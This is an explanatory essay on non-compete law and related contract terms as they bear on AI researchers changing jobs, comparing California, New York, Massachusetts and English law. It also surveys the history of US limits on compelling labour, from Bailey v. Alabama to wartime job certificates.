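# Non-compete law and the legal limits on restricting where AI researchers work

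## What can and cannot tie a researcher to an employer

Non-compete law determines when an employer can enforce a non-compete, a contract term that bars a worker from joining or starting a competitor for a time after the job ends. Courts in England, New York and most other American states enforce non-competes they find reasonable. California voids nearly all of them under a statute dating from 1872. Employers also use other contract terms to keep people or protect what they know, and the rules for those vary from place to place too.

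Restrictions on where researchers can work matter in artificial intelligence because relatively few people know how to build the most capable systems, and those people change jobs. In June 2026, two well-known researchers announced within two days of each other that they were leaving Google DeepMind for rivals, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer (the design underlying ChatGPT), went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic.

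Much of what AI researchers know is tacit skill and judgement, learned by doing the work and never fully written down. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites older research finding that firms gained technical know-how by hiring engineers from employers that had it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces nearly every significant frontier model (a model among the most capable of its day) back through OpenAI, which drew its own talent mainly from Google Brain. This suggests that knowledge moves with people, but it does not measure how much one person takes to a new employer. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), which follows job moves among 16,000 American firms, acknowledges that little is known about whether and how AI knowledge spreads through such moves.

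Some proposals for slowing AI would allow frontier work only in approved projects. A government that adopted one would care a good deal about where these researchers go, because controlling computer chips would not be enough. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those advances took less computing power than eight high-end chips supply, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. The people are easier to count, and Scher puts the number relevant to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands. This argument assumes that humans still do the research, but Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

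### Quitting, and the terms that make it costly

Most American employees, including AI researchers, work at will, which means either side can end the job at any time and for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. According to an OpenAI memo quoted by Fortune (2026), Barret Zoph, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, told its chief executive, Mira Murati, in January 2026 that he was considering leaving, and she fired him two days later. OpenAI hired him. Accounts of why he lost the job conflict, but an at-will employer rarely needs a reason to fire someone, and a worker never needs one to quit. In Britain, employers and employees normally have to give each other notice.

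A researcher is free to leave an employer unless something, usually the contract, restricts the move.

The most direct such term is the non-compete. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, defined it for a national ban that never took effect. Under that definition, a term is a non-compete if it prohibits a worker from taking another job or starting a business after leaving, penalises the worker for doing so, or "functions to prevent" it (FTC, 2024). The agency's examples of outright prohibition include a term that barred a sandwich chain's staff from working for another sandwich shop within three miles of any of the chain's branches for two years, and one that barred a steel executive from working for competing firms anywhere in the world for a year.

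A non-compete that penalizes competition is easier to miss than one that forbids it. When an accountant in Buffalo accepted a promotion in 1989, he agreed that if he served any client of the firm's Buffalo office within 18 months of leaving, he would pay the firm one and a half times that client's last annual fees. He remained free to compete, but in *BDO Seidman v. Hirshberg* (1999) the New York Court of Appeals still examined the agreement as a form of non-compete.

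When a worker breaks a non-compete, the former employer can sue for damages or for a sum fixed in the contract. It usually prefers an injunction, a court order to stay out of the new job, which a worker can be punished for contempt for disobeying. Damages come late, and a company would struggle to prove how much money a rival's better model had cost it.

Many non-competes work without any lawsuit. According to the British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), around 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting about six months. Workers may obey even an unenforceable clause, because the loser in an English court generally pays the winner's legal costs.

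A notice period works differently because the worker is still an employee during it. An employer that does not want a departing researcher in the building can impose garden leave, during which the researcher stays employed and paid but does no work and may not start a job elsewhere. According to the British government's guide *Handing in your notice*, employees should expect the same pay and contractual benefits throughout. The FTC did not count such an arrangement as a non-compete, provided that the worker really remained employed on the same total pay, because the restriction ends when the job does. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some researchers away from rivals for six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025).

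A researcher who leaves before the notice period ends is in breach of contract. The old employer can claim its losses, and in England it can also ask a judge to bar the researcher from working for the rival until the period ends. Jasmine El Hamidi, a Toronto employment lawyer interviewed for Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026), warned that a company that presses a recruit to start early may also be liable.

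A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to disclose or use the employer's secret information. A researcher who has signed one can still join a competitor immediately. If the researcher breaks that promise, the employer's remedy is damages or an injunction against further use. Much of this protection exists even without a signed agreement, because statutes forbid the misuse of trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

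A confidentiality agreement can amount to a non-compete if it covers too much. According to the FTC, an ordinary confidentiality agreement does not cover a worker's general training, knowledge, skill and experience, or anything that other employers or the public could readily find out. In *Brown v. TGS Management*, a 2020 case that the agency relied on, an agreement defined confidential information so broadly that the employee could never again have worked in the securities field. A California court refused to enforce it because it was in effect a non-compete.

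The line between a researcher's experience and an employer's secrets is unusually hard to draw in AI research. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that finding out which ones fail takes a lot of computing power. Suppose a researcher has watched an expensive training run go wrong and would now never try that method again. The researcher cannot forget what they learned, and a sensible person could argue either that it is experience, which the researcher may take anywhere, or that it is the employer's secret.

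A non-solicitation clause is narrower and forbids a former employee to recruit old colleagues or approach the old employer's customers. In AI, the ban on recruiting colleagues matters most. The clause does not stop anyone from changing jobs or a colleague from following unprompted, but a team leader who takes the team along risks a suit for damages or an injunction against further recruiting. El Hamidi told Canadian HR Reporter that here too the new employer can share the risk.

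Pay that a researcher has not yet received can also tie them to an employer. AI companies pay partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves early loses the rest. The employee has made no promise to stay, so there is nothing for a court to enforce. The amounts can be very large. *AI Spillover is Different* cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025.

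The FTC accepted clauses that require a worker to repay a bonus for leaving too soon, as long as the repayment is no larger than the bonus and does not depend on where the worker goes next. If the worker loses the money only by joining a competitor, the agency called the term a non-compete, because it penalises competing.

Pay is also the only tie that a rival can buy out, which may be why large sums hold researchers less well than one might expect. According to Axios, Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team, but he still left. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August that four co-founders had left Thinking Machines within a year.

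### When a court will enforce a non-compete

Where no statute settles the matter, judges use a test of reasonableness, which they usually trace to a dispute over a London bakehouse. Reynolds, a baker, assigned Mitchel the lease of a bakehouse in the parish of St Andrew's, Holborn, for five years. He promised not to bake in the parish during that time, or to pay £50 if he did. He baked there anyway, and Mitchel sued for the money. Reynolds answered that he had served his apprenticeship as a baker and that a bond against practising his own trade was void.

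In *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), the Court of Queen's Bench upheld Reynolds's promise not to compete with Mitchel. Chief Justice Parker was still suspicious of all such promises, because they can deprive a man of his livelihood and the public of a useful worker. They also invite abuse, and Parker singled out masters who demanded bonds from their apprentices to keep them from setting up competing businesses. A court should therefore presume a restraint bad unless the circumstances show a fair bargain. Reynolds's promise met that test because Mitchel had taken over a business, and the promise covered one parish for exactly as long as the lease. A promise not to trade anywhere in England would have been void whatever the price, because, as Parker put it, "what does it signify to a tradesman in London, what another does at Newcastle?"

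The case concerned the transfer of a business, though it is often cited as the source of the modern rule for employees. The test that courts now apply to employees developed in the nineteenth century, when English judges also abandoned the flat rule against nationwide restraints. Under the New York Court of Appeals' modern version, a restraint is valid only if it is no greater than the employer's legitimate interest requires, does not impose undue hardship on the employee, and does not injure the public.

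In practice, most of the argument is about the employer's interest. New York recognises an interest in protecting trade secrets and confidential customer lists, and in avoiding competition from someone whose services are "unique or extraordinary". Wanting to keep a good employee away from a competitor does not count. The Buffalo accountant's services were not unique or extraordinary, but those of a researcher whom several companies are trying to hire for tens of millions of dollars might be.

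Once an employer has an interest to protect, the restraint must fit that interest in time, place and scope. Geographic limits matter less for an AI company than limits on time and scope, because its rivals can sell worldwide from anywhere. If the secret is the recipe for a model due out in the spring, a six-month ban is much easier to defend than a two-year one, and a ban on training language models is easier to defend than a ban on working in AI. In England, the Department for Business and Trade expects courts to uphold bans longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. The employer bears the burden there, as Parker's presumption would suggest. New York courts likewise describe non-competes in employment as "not favored" and enforce them only as far as they are reasonable and necessary.

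### Staying, working elsewhere, and using what one knows

The law treats three restrictions on AI researchers very differently: forcing them to stay, forbidding them to work elsewhere, and forbidding them to use what they know. Public discussion of "locking in" researchers tends to confuse the three.

None of the terms above compels a researcher to keep working for an employer. American and English courts do not order an unwilling employee to do the job, even one who promised to stay for a fixed number of years. The employer can get money and, in some cases, an injunction that keeps the employee from working for a competitor until the promised term ends. During garden leave, the employer still pays the researcher, who stays at home, and this prevents the researcher from working for a competitor.

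A non-compete forbids a researcher to work elsewhere, and garden leave does the same for a shorter time. Neither gives the former employer any research. A determined researcher can wait out the year and then move, but some of what they know will be stale by then.

A ban on using knowledge leaves the researcher free to take the new job, but the old employer struggles to prove a violation because it cannot see what the researcher says there. It is much easier to check where a person works than what they have revealed, which is a large part of the appeal of non-competes. Employers are also tempted to broaden confidentiality agreements until they work as non-competes, as in *Brown*.

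The same distinction applies to a government, but the reasonableness test governs restraints that people agree to. As early as 1711, Parker dealt separately with restraints imposed without consent, by royal grant, local custom or by-law, and judged them on other grounds, including Magna Carta. A statute confining experts to approved projects would also be imposed without consent, so a finding that a contract term is reasonable is little guide to whether a legislature could impose the same limit.

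We can compare the rules using one example. A researcher works on pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. The researcher knows which data the next model will use and which methods failed at scale, and wants to leave for a direct rival to do much the same work. The contract contains a 12-month non-compete, three months' notice with a right to impose garden leave, a confidentiality agreement and a non-solicitation clause. The researcher also has a large block of unvested shares. Under this same contract, how soon the researcher can start the new job and what the old employer can do about it depend on whether the researcher is in San Francisco, New York or London.

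## California's ban on non-competes, 1872 to the present

A San Francisco researcher's 12-month non-compete is void under Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which provides that a contract stopping someone from doing any kind of lawful work "is to that extent void". The statute has a few exceptions, but none covers an ordinary employee. California judges apply this rule without considering whether the clause is reasonable or what the employer was trying to protect.

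The California Legislature enacted the rule in 1872 as section 1673 of the Civil Code, but it did not begin as a protection for workers. Justice Liu (2020) traced its later history for the state's Supreme Court in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc*. The commissioners who annotated the code complained that judges had allowed restraints of trade to a "dangerous extent" and singled out two decisions upholding promises not to compete in running boats. But they also described the new section as consistent with two decisions that had applied the ordinary test of reasonableness, one of which had upheld a non-compete. Liu concluded that the Legislature had not meant to void every restraint.

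Judges were stricter about restraints on people who had left a job or sold a business. A man who had sold his stock in an advertising company had promised to stay out of bill posting. In 1899 the court refused to enforce his promise, and it did not consider whether the promise was reasonable. The Legislature moved the rule to section 16600 in 1941, in almost the same words. In 1965 the court applied it to a company that had stopped paying a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. The company had not forbidden him to compete, but the court held that stopping his pension for doing so was also a restraint.

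The words "to that extent void" mean that a court strikes out the restraint and leaves the rest of the contract in force. The researcher keeps the salary and vested shares, and still owes the employer confidentiality. If part of a restraint falls within an exception, a court can enforce that part. No part of an employee's non-compete does, so the clause would still be void if a judge cut the ban from 12 months to three.

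### Narrow clauses, colleagues and other companies

For years employers argued that the ban allowed narrow restraints. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, read section 16600 as voiding only restraints that shut a person out of a profession altogether. On that reading, an employer could still bar a worker from serving a few clients or working in a small part of the market.

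In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's ban has no exception for narrow non-competes. Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the accounting firm's Los Angeles office. To get the job in 1997, he had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, and that for 12 months he would not solicit any of the office's recent clients. He could still work for any other employer, including a client.

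Andersen began selling off its business in 2002, after prosecutors indicted it in the Enron investigation. The bank HSBC bought part of the tax practice and offered Edwards a job if he signed a document giving up his claims against Andersen. In exchange, Andersen would release him from the non-compete. He refused, Andersen fired him, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

The trial judge upheld the non-compete because it was narrow and left Edwards able to practise. The California Supreme Court held it void. It reasoned that the Legislature could have limited section 16600 to unreasonable restraints but had not, and that judges should not add their own exception. New York's highest court had tested a very similar clause, the one the Buffalo accountant signed, for reasonableness. After *Edwards*, an AI company in California cannot make a non-compete enforceable by limiting it to three named rivals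 or to work on pre-training.

Employers can also be sued for relying on a void clause. Proskauer's *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008), a law firm's note on the decision, warned that a company may be liable if it uses an unenforceable non-compete to interfere with a former employee's prospects. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a guide for employers, describes a 2010 case in which a company fired a recruit because the job breached the recruit's non-compete with a previous employer. The court allowed the recruit to sue for wrongful dismissal.

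*California Non-Compete Section 16600 in 2026* (2026), a guide from the legal-data company Vaquill, points out that the court in *Edwards* did not rule on the terms protecting Andersen's trade secrets or the one that stopped Edwards from recruiting its staff, because he had not challenged them.

The question about recruiting staff reached a California appeals court ten years later. Justice Benke (2018), in *Amn Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya Healthcare Servs., Inc*, considered four recruiters who had left AMN, a supplier of temporary nurses, for a competitor. Each had promised that, for at least a year, they would not induce any AMN employee to leave. AMN employed the nurses it placed in hospitals, so the promise kept the recruiters from approaching those nurses, even though recruiting temporary nurses was their job. The court held the clause void because it stopped them practising "their chosen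 profession", a phrase that Paul Hastings, another law firm, quotes from the opinion. It also upheld an order forbidding AMN to enforce the clause against its other former employees in California.

It is less clear what this means for a research lead who is not a recruiter by trade but persuades three colleagues to follow. In 1985 another California court applied a reasonableness test to an executive's promise not to raid a former employer's staff. According to Vaquill, Benke doubted that the 1985 decision had survived *Edwards*, but also distinguished it because AMN's recruiters were not executives. An AI company could argue that its team leaders are executives. The researcher probably has the better argument, since *Edwards* left no test of reasonableness for restraints on former employees, and several courts have since struck down similar clauses. As of June 2025 the California Supreme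 Court had not decided the point.

Courts apply section 16600 less strictly to contracts between companies than to employment contracts. In *Ixchel*, the drug company Biogen had agreed to pay another company, Forward, $1.25 billion to settle a patent dispute and license Forward's patents. As part of the deal, Forward had to stop developing drugs with a certain active ingredient, so it had to abandon a joint project with Ixchel. Ixchel argued that section 16600 made this term void.

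Liu agreed that the section covers contracts between businesses and acknowledged that its wording, read in isolation, suggests that any such restraint is void. But the court held that judges should apply a "rule of reason" to these contracts, asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Earlier courts had taken roughly this approach, upholding a resale price for olive oil and an exclusive deal to distribute whiskey, and striking down a lobster contract designed to create a monopoly. Liu also worried that a literal reading could void franchises and exclusive supply contracts, which always restrain somebody and often help a newcomer get started. *Edwards*, by contrast, rested on a person's freedom to choose where to work. The Ninth Circuit later let the Biogen term stand, in its own *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.* (2020), after Ixchel failed to contest a lower court's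 finding that the term was reasonable.

If an AI developer promises to buy computing power from only one cloud company, a court will weigh the promise under the rule of reason. A no-hire pact between the same two companies is harder to classify because the contract is between businesses but restricts workers. Since 2024, section 16600 has expressly covered contracts that restrain someone who never signed them.

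### Founders who sell their companies

Californians' non-competes are most reliably enforceable when they are selling a business. Section 16601 allows a buyer to take such a promise from a person who sells the goodwill of a business (roughly, its reputation and customer relationships), an owner who disposes of their entire stake in a business, or an owner whose company sells substantially all its assets together with the goodwill. The reason, similar to the one in *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, is that nobody would pay full price for a business if the seller could open the same one next door.

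The seller's promise not to compete must name a geographic area where the company did business, which could be very large for an AI start-up with customers in many countries. The promise lasts only while the buyer carries on a similar business there, but the section sets no maximum number of years. Sections 16602 and 16602.5 allow similar promises from partners when they leave a partnership or it dissolves, and from members of a limited liability company.

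If a founder sells an AI start-up to a large developer, joins the developer as an employee and quits a year later, a non-compete in the employment contract is void, but one that the founder agreed to as a seller can still apply. Vaquill warns buyers against putting the start-up's rank-and-file engineers under a seller's non-compete, because employees who own no part of the company aren't selling anything. However, AI start-ups commonly pay engineers partly in shares, and a buyer could argue that an engineer who sells even a small holding is a selling owner. The smaller the stake, the more the clause looks like an ordinary employee non-compete.

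A company that hires a start-up's founders and licenses its technology, without acquiring their shares or the start-up's goodwill, has not bought a business from them. The wording of section 16601 therefore does not allow it to enforce a non-compete against them.

### The 2024 laws

Employers kept putting non-competes into California contracts after *Edwards*. Legislators complained in an April 2023 draft of *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) that companies were still having employees sign clauses that were plainly void. Employers had little reason to stop until two laws took effect on 1 January 2024, since they lost nothing by including a void clause and some workers would obey it.

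The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (AB 1076, 2023) wrote *Edwards* into section 16600, which now voids employee non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored". It also made it unlawful to include a void non-compete in an employment contract. Employers had to send each affected worker an individual notice, by post and email, by 14 February 2024, saying that the clause was void. This included former employees who had worked for the company after 1 January 2022.

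A breach of AB 1076 counts as unfair competition, for which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each contract as one violation, a company with 1,000 unlawful contracts would face at most $2.5 million. That might matter to a restaurant chain, but it is small compared with the $200 million or more that Meta reportedly offered individual researchers. Vaquill cites a report that in May 2025 a machine operator sued the eyewear company Oakley in the first proposed class action over missing notices.

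SB 699 added section 16600.5 to the Business and Professions Code, which makes it a civil violation for an employer to sign a void non-compete or attempt to enforce one. Employees, former employees and job applicants can sue for damages and an injunction. If they win, the employer pays their legal fees, but the section gives a winning employer no right to recover its own. A former employer's letter threatening to enforce a void non-compete against a researcher may itself count as an attempt to enforce it, which would give the researcher grounds to sue. The April draft of the bill would also have let the state's Attorney General sue under this section, but the Legislature removed that power before passing the bill.

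The most ambitious part of SB 699 makes void non-competes unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed" and bars employers from trying to enforce them even if the whole job took place outside California. Holland & Knight (2023), a law firm, quotes the Legislature's finding that California's policy "trumps other state laws when an employee seeks employment in California". If courts in every state accepted that, an AI researcher in Boston could escape a non-compete by accepting a job in San Francisco.

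### When another state's court disagrees

In early 2024, Michael Hermalyn lived in New Jersey and worked for DraftKings, a sports-betting company based in Massachusetts. His contract contained a one-year non-compete and a term choosing Massachusetts law, which allows non-competes for many senior employees. On 1 February he accepted a job in Los Angeles with a rival, Fanatics, resigned from DraftKings and asked a California court to declare the non-compete unenforceable, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *First Circuit Doubles Down on Massachusetts Decision Enforcing Noncompete*.

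DraftKings sued Hermalyn in federal court in Massachusetts. The judge applied Massachusetts law and barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year. Hermalyn appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and lost. Judge Thompson explained in *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024) that Hermalyn could avoid the law named in his contract only if California had a "materially greater interest" in the dispute than Massachusetts.

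The court found that it did not. Hermalyn had never worked for DraftKings from California. He had travelled to Massachusetts at least 25 times in two and a half years, and any harm to DraftKings would occur there. Massachusetts had also deliberately chosen its own policy. In 2009, a legislator proposed a ban modelled on California's. Venture capitalists were then crediting that rule for California's lead in technology start-ups, a belief that economists have since tried to test. After years of argument, Massachusetts settled in 2018 on a compromise that banned non-competes for many lower-level workers and limited most other non-competes to a year.

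SB 699 did not change the result. Thompson noted that the committee working on California's new laws had conceded that they "cannot dictate to courts outside of its jurisdiction".

Hermalyn also asked the court to exclude California from the injunction. The court refused because online sports betting is illegal in California, so he would have been dealing with customers in other states from Los Angeles, and the exemption would have defeated the ban. An AI developer in San Francisco also serves customers across the country, so a judge could easily reason the same way about a researcher who moves there from Boston.

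Hermalyn would probably have fared better if he had already been working in California. In 2018 the highest court in Massachusetts applied California law to an employee named Hernandez, even though his contract chose Massachusetts law, because he had lived and worked in California both before and after changing jobs. Thompson pointed out that the decision did not consider the compromise enacted that year, so it may carry less weight now. Still, the location of a researcher's old job seems to matter more than the location of the new one.

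Section 925 of the Labor Code also protects people who already live and work in California. An employer cannot require them, as a condition of employment, to accept a term that sends their disputes to another state or takes away the protection of California law, and the employee can cancel any such term. The main loophole, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), is that the section does not help an employee whose own lawyer negotiated the contract. Few workers have such a lawyer, but a researcher negotiating a package worth tens of millions of dollars very likely does.

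The reach of section 16600.5 is uncertain even within California. Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* found that no California appeals court had interpreted the section in its first year, and that lawyers disagreed about whether it helps people who signed while living elsewhere and then moved. Redmond and Gressel (2024), in *Calif. Out-Of-State Noncompete Ban Faces Several Hurdles*, reported that people relying on the section had run into procedural obstacles. The section also doesn't specify whether a worker can use it to stop a lawsuit already under way in another state. Until courts settle these questions, the outcome of a dispute may depend largely on which court acts first.

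### Notice periods, long contracts and repayment

Garden leave is a poor substitute for a non-compete in California because it lasts only as long as the job, and most employees there can quit whenever they like. Once a researcher has resigned, a term that keeps them from joining a rival restrains a former employee, which *Edwards* forbids. If the contract requires three months' notice, the employer can argue that the researcher remains an employee until the notice runs out. It might then claim damages for the early departure, though it would have to prove what the missing weeks cost. An order keeping the researcher out of the new job would closely resemble a short non-compete, and a California judge would have good reason to refuse it.

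In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that a company is not liable for luring away another's at-will employee unless it uses independently unlawful means. A rival that only offers better pay is therefore not liable.

A company could instead ask a researcher to sign up for a fixed number of years, as Hollywood studios once did with actors. Section 2855 of the Labor Code prevents an employer from enforcing a personal services contract against an employee for more than seven years. Warner Bros. tried to extend the actress Olivia de Havilland's contract past that limit by suspending her when she turned down parts and adding the time to the end. In *de Havilland v. Warner Bros.* (1944), a California appeals court held that the limit meant seven calendar years, so the studio could no longer hold her to the contract.

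California's seven-year limit on enforcing personal service contracts does little for AI researchers because their field changes so much in that time. ChatGPT, for example, was released in November 2022. At-will employment makes it easy for researchers to leave. A researcher who gave that up to sign a three-year contract would risk an injunction against joining a competitor before the term ended.

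Some employers also discourage workers from leaving by requiring those who leave early to repay training costs or a signing bonus. A legislative analysis of the California Assembly's *AB 1697* (2026) observed that repayment terms for training were spreading as governments moved to ban non-competes. California restricted these "stay-or-pay" terms in 2025 through AB 692, which originally applied to contracts signed from 1 January 2026. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed an amendment that suspended the restrictions for all of 2026. They now apply to contracts signed on or after 1 January 2027, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026).

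For those contracts, an employer generally may not make a worker pay a debt, penalty or fee because the job has ended. Signing bonuses are an exception if the employer meets certain conditions. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the worker must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer before signing. The worker must also have the option of receiving the bonus at the end of the retention period, with nothing to repay. That period can last no more than two years, and the amount owed must fall in proportion to the time worked. The employer can require repayment only if the worker chose to leave or committed misconduct. A researcher who took a $10 million signing bonus and quit after 18 months of a two-year period would owe at most $2.5 million.

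If an employer breaks these rules, the worker can recover actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In *California's TRAP Reset*, Rosenquist asks whether a contract signed in 2026 becomes subject to the new rules if the parties amend it in 2027, a question AI companies may soon face. The act does not appear to stop unvested shares from lapsing when someone leaves. Its examples of forbidden charges, such as a quit fee or the cost of hiring a replacement, are sums a worker has to pay, whereas a researcher who forfeits unvested shares pays nothing.

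### The researcher in San Francisco

If the researcher in San Francisco resigns on Friday, they can probably start at the rival on Monday. The employer cannot enforce the 12-month non-compete, broke the law by including it, and risks paying the researcher's legal fees if it tries to enforce it. The employer might have a modest claim for damages if the researcher leaves without working the notice period. The ban on recruiting colleagues is probably void too, although this is less certain for a researcher who ran a large team.

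The unvested shares are a bigger deterrent. The researcher loses them by leaving, whether or not the next job is with a competitor. If the contract had taken them away only from people who joined a competitor, the shares would have resembled the pension that the California Supreme Court protected in 1965, and the researcher could have fought to keep them.

The confidentiality agreement still applies, unless it is as broad as the one in *Brown v. TGS Management*. The researcher may not disclose which data the old employer's next model will use. But California courts reject inevitable disclosure, the argument that someone in such a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. The employer therefore needs evidence of actual or threatened misuse to sue.

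Section 16600 protects AI researchers only from contracts. It would not protect them from an Act of Congress that restricted where they could work, because valid federal law overrides state law.

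## How the US government held workers and secrets, 1911 to 1980

The Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution is the main obstacle to any American law, including an Act of Congress, that would order a researcher to stay in a job. Adopted in 1865, it abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude, except as a punishment for crime", and it binds private employers as well as governments.

The leading cases are about poor labourers who owed their employers money. On 26 December 1907, Alonzo Bailey agreed to work for an Alabama company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15 and was to deduct $1.25 a month from his wages to recover it. He quit in early February. Alabama punished workers who took an advance intending to cheat the employer, and since 1903 it had let juries infer that intent merely because a worker had quit without repaying. A rule of evidence also barred Bailey from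 testifying about his intent. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $30, with 136 days of hard labour if he could not pay the fine and costs.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Bailey's conviction in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Justice Hughes reasoned that the statute punished fraud in name only, since a worker who stayed and worked off the debt faced no penalty. He explained that someone who breaks an employment contract may owe damages, but the state cannot force them to work, whether with a guard or the threat of prison, even if they agreed to the job as Bailey had.

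Florida kept a similar law anyway. In January 1943, a county judge fined a labourer named Pollock $100, or 60 days in jail, for failing to work off a $5 advance. Pollock had no lawyer and pleaded guilty. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the whole statute in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), and Justice Jackson explained why the power to quit protects even workers who never use it. A worker's defence against low pay, long hours or bad treatment is "the right to change employers". An employer who can compel people to stay has little reason to treat them well, and conditions also get worse for everyone who competes with them for work. Jackson concluded that no state could make quitting any part of a crime.

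Jackson's reasoning is broader than the decision. Both cases concerned people punished for quitting. A law that let AI researchers resign but barred them from working at any other laboratory would not force anyone to work, but it would take away most of what Jackson valued in the right to quit. Neither case settles whether such a law would be constitutional.

Military conscription is the major exception. In 1917, Congress made men between 21 and 30 liable for service in the First World War, and several who refused to register argued that the draft was involuntary servitude. Gillman, Graber and Whittington note in *Selective Draft Law Cases* that the Supreme Court had never before considered the federal power to draft citizens. The Court unanimously rejected the challenge.

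Chief Justice White's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918) is almost entirely about Congress's power to raise armies. White addressed the Thirteenth Amendment in one sentence, saying he could not conceive how a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" to defend the nation could be servitude. This is closer to an assertion than an argument, and it gives little indication of how far the exception to the amendment's ban on involuntary servitude extends. The exception plainly covers soldiers, but it is much less clear that it would cover a civilian whom the government ordered to work in a laboratory.

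### Why a court may forbid a rival job

Private employers have a partial substitute for forced work, which comes from a dispute between two London opera houses. The singer Johanna Wagner agreed to perform at Benjamin Lumley's theatre from 1 April to 1 July 1852 and to sing nowhere else during that time. Frederick Gye, who managed Covent Garden, then offered her more money. Lumley asked for an injunction to stop her from singing there. According to e-lawresources' *Lumley v Wagner (1852) 42 ER 687 High Court of Chancery*, she argued that this would in effect order her to sing for Lumley, which no court would do.

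Lord St Leonards, the Lord Chancellor, agreed that he could not make the opera singer Wagner perform, but he granted an injunction holding her to her promise not to sing for anyone else. *Lumley v. Wagner*, a passage from a treatise on contracts, criticizes this as contrary to rules judges had generally accepted. The injunction did not get Wagner to perform for Lumley during the contract term. Lumley also sued Gye, in *Lumley v. Gye*, for enticing her away. A company that lures a researcher out of a fixed-term contract today risks a similar claim.

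American courts adopted the same approach. In 1883 a federal court said that a judge could use an injunction to enforce a distinguished artist's contract for exclusive services, because nobody could calculate the loss if the artist left. New York's modern concern with "unique or extraordinary" services has a similar logic, and a leading AI researcher is probably the technology industry's closest equivalent to such an artist.

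Courts refuse to order people to work because a judge cannot supervise the work, forcing people who have fallen out to work together does little good, and such an order looks uncomfortably like servitude. Supervision is especially difficult for research, because a judge could find out whether a researcher came to the office but could hardly tell whether they were trying.

Krawiec and Oman (2025), in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts*, think the absolute rule is a mistake. The rule matters only for people who have agreed to stay for a fixed term, many of whom are executives, athletes and entertainers with good lawyers. They would let a court order such people to perform if the contract expressly allowed it and the two sides had roughly equal bargaining power. They regard non-competes and repayment clauses as clumsy substitutes for such an order. A researcher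 who negotiates a fixed-term, eight-figure contract through a lawyer would fit their proposal well.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Thirteenth Amendment forbids courts from ordering people to perform service contracts. Oman, in *Specific Performance and the Thirteenth Amendment*, argues that "involuntary servitude" had a specific meaning in 1865 that did not include every such order. That may be right as history, but a court would enforce its order by fining or jailing people who disobeyed, and Justice Jackson wrote in *Pollock* that a state may not command servitude "even if it was voluntarily contracted for". Oman could answer that three well-paid years at a laboratory are not servitude.

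In *Specific Performance*, Dagan and Heller defend the existing rule differently, arguing that contract law should respect the autonomy of a person's future self, who may no longer want what the earlier self promised. This seems the better argument for researchers, whose view of a project can change greatly once they see what it is producing.

### Certificates for changing jobs, 1942 to 1945

During the Second World War, the federal government tried to keep millions of civilians in war work without making it a crime to leave. Employers had already tried to keep their workers in 1940 and 1941, when firms in many areas made "antipirating agreements" not to hire away each other's workers, an early form of the no-hire pact. According to *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter in the government's history of its wartime administration, these agreements tended to collapse because everyone was short of labour.

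President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942. At first it had little power of its own and served mostly as a place to discuss policy. In December he gave it authority to regulate all hiring in any area its chairman designated critical.

Its main tool was the certificate of availability, also called a statement of availability. After officials listed the activities essential to the war, employers in those industries agreed, area by area, not to hire each other's workers without a certificate. Workers who wanted to change jobs asked their current employer for one, and if the employer refused, they could apply to the United States Employment Service, the public network of job offices. Baltimore had the first plan in August 1942, and Buffalo, Louisville and Detroit had theirs by December.

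A worker without a certificate could still quit, but would have trouble getting hired afterwards because the restriction applied to the new employer. At first, employers faced only mild pressure to comply. Under a revised plan in Buffalo, an employer that hired outside the approved channels could lose the help of the Employment Service, which mattered only if it needed help finding workers.

The government also tried to remove the financial incentive to change jobs. In April 1943, Roosevelt authorised the commission's chairman to stop employers from hiring people at more than their previous pay, unless the move would help the war effort. In *Effects of "Hold the Line" Executive Order*, a memorandum to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Krost and Williams (1943) interpreted this as a power to stop people from changing jobs for higher wages. They thought the government had very little chance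 of freezing wages as rigidly as the order implied.

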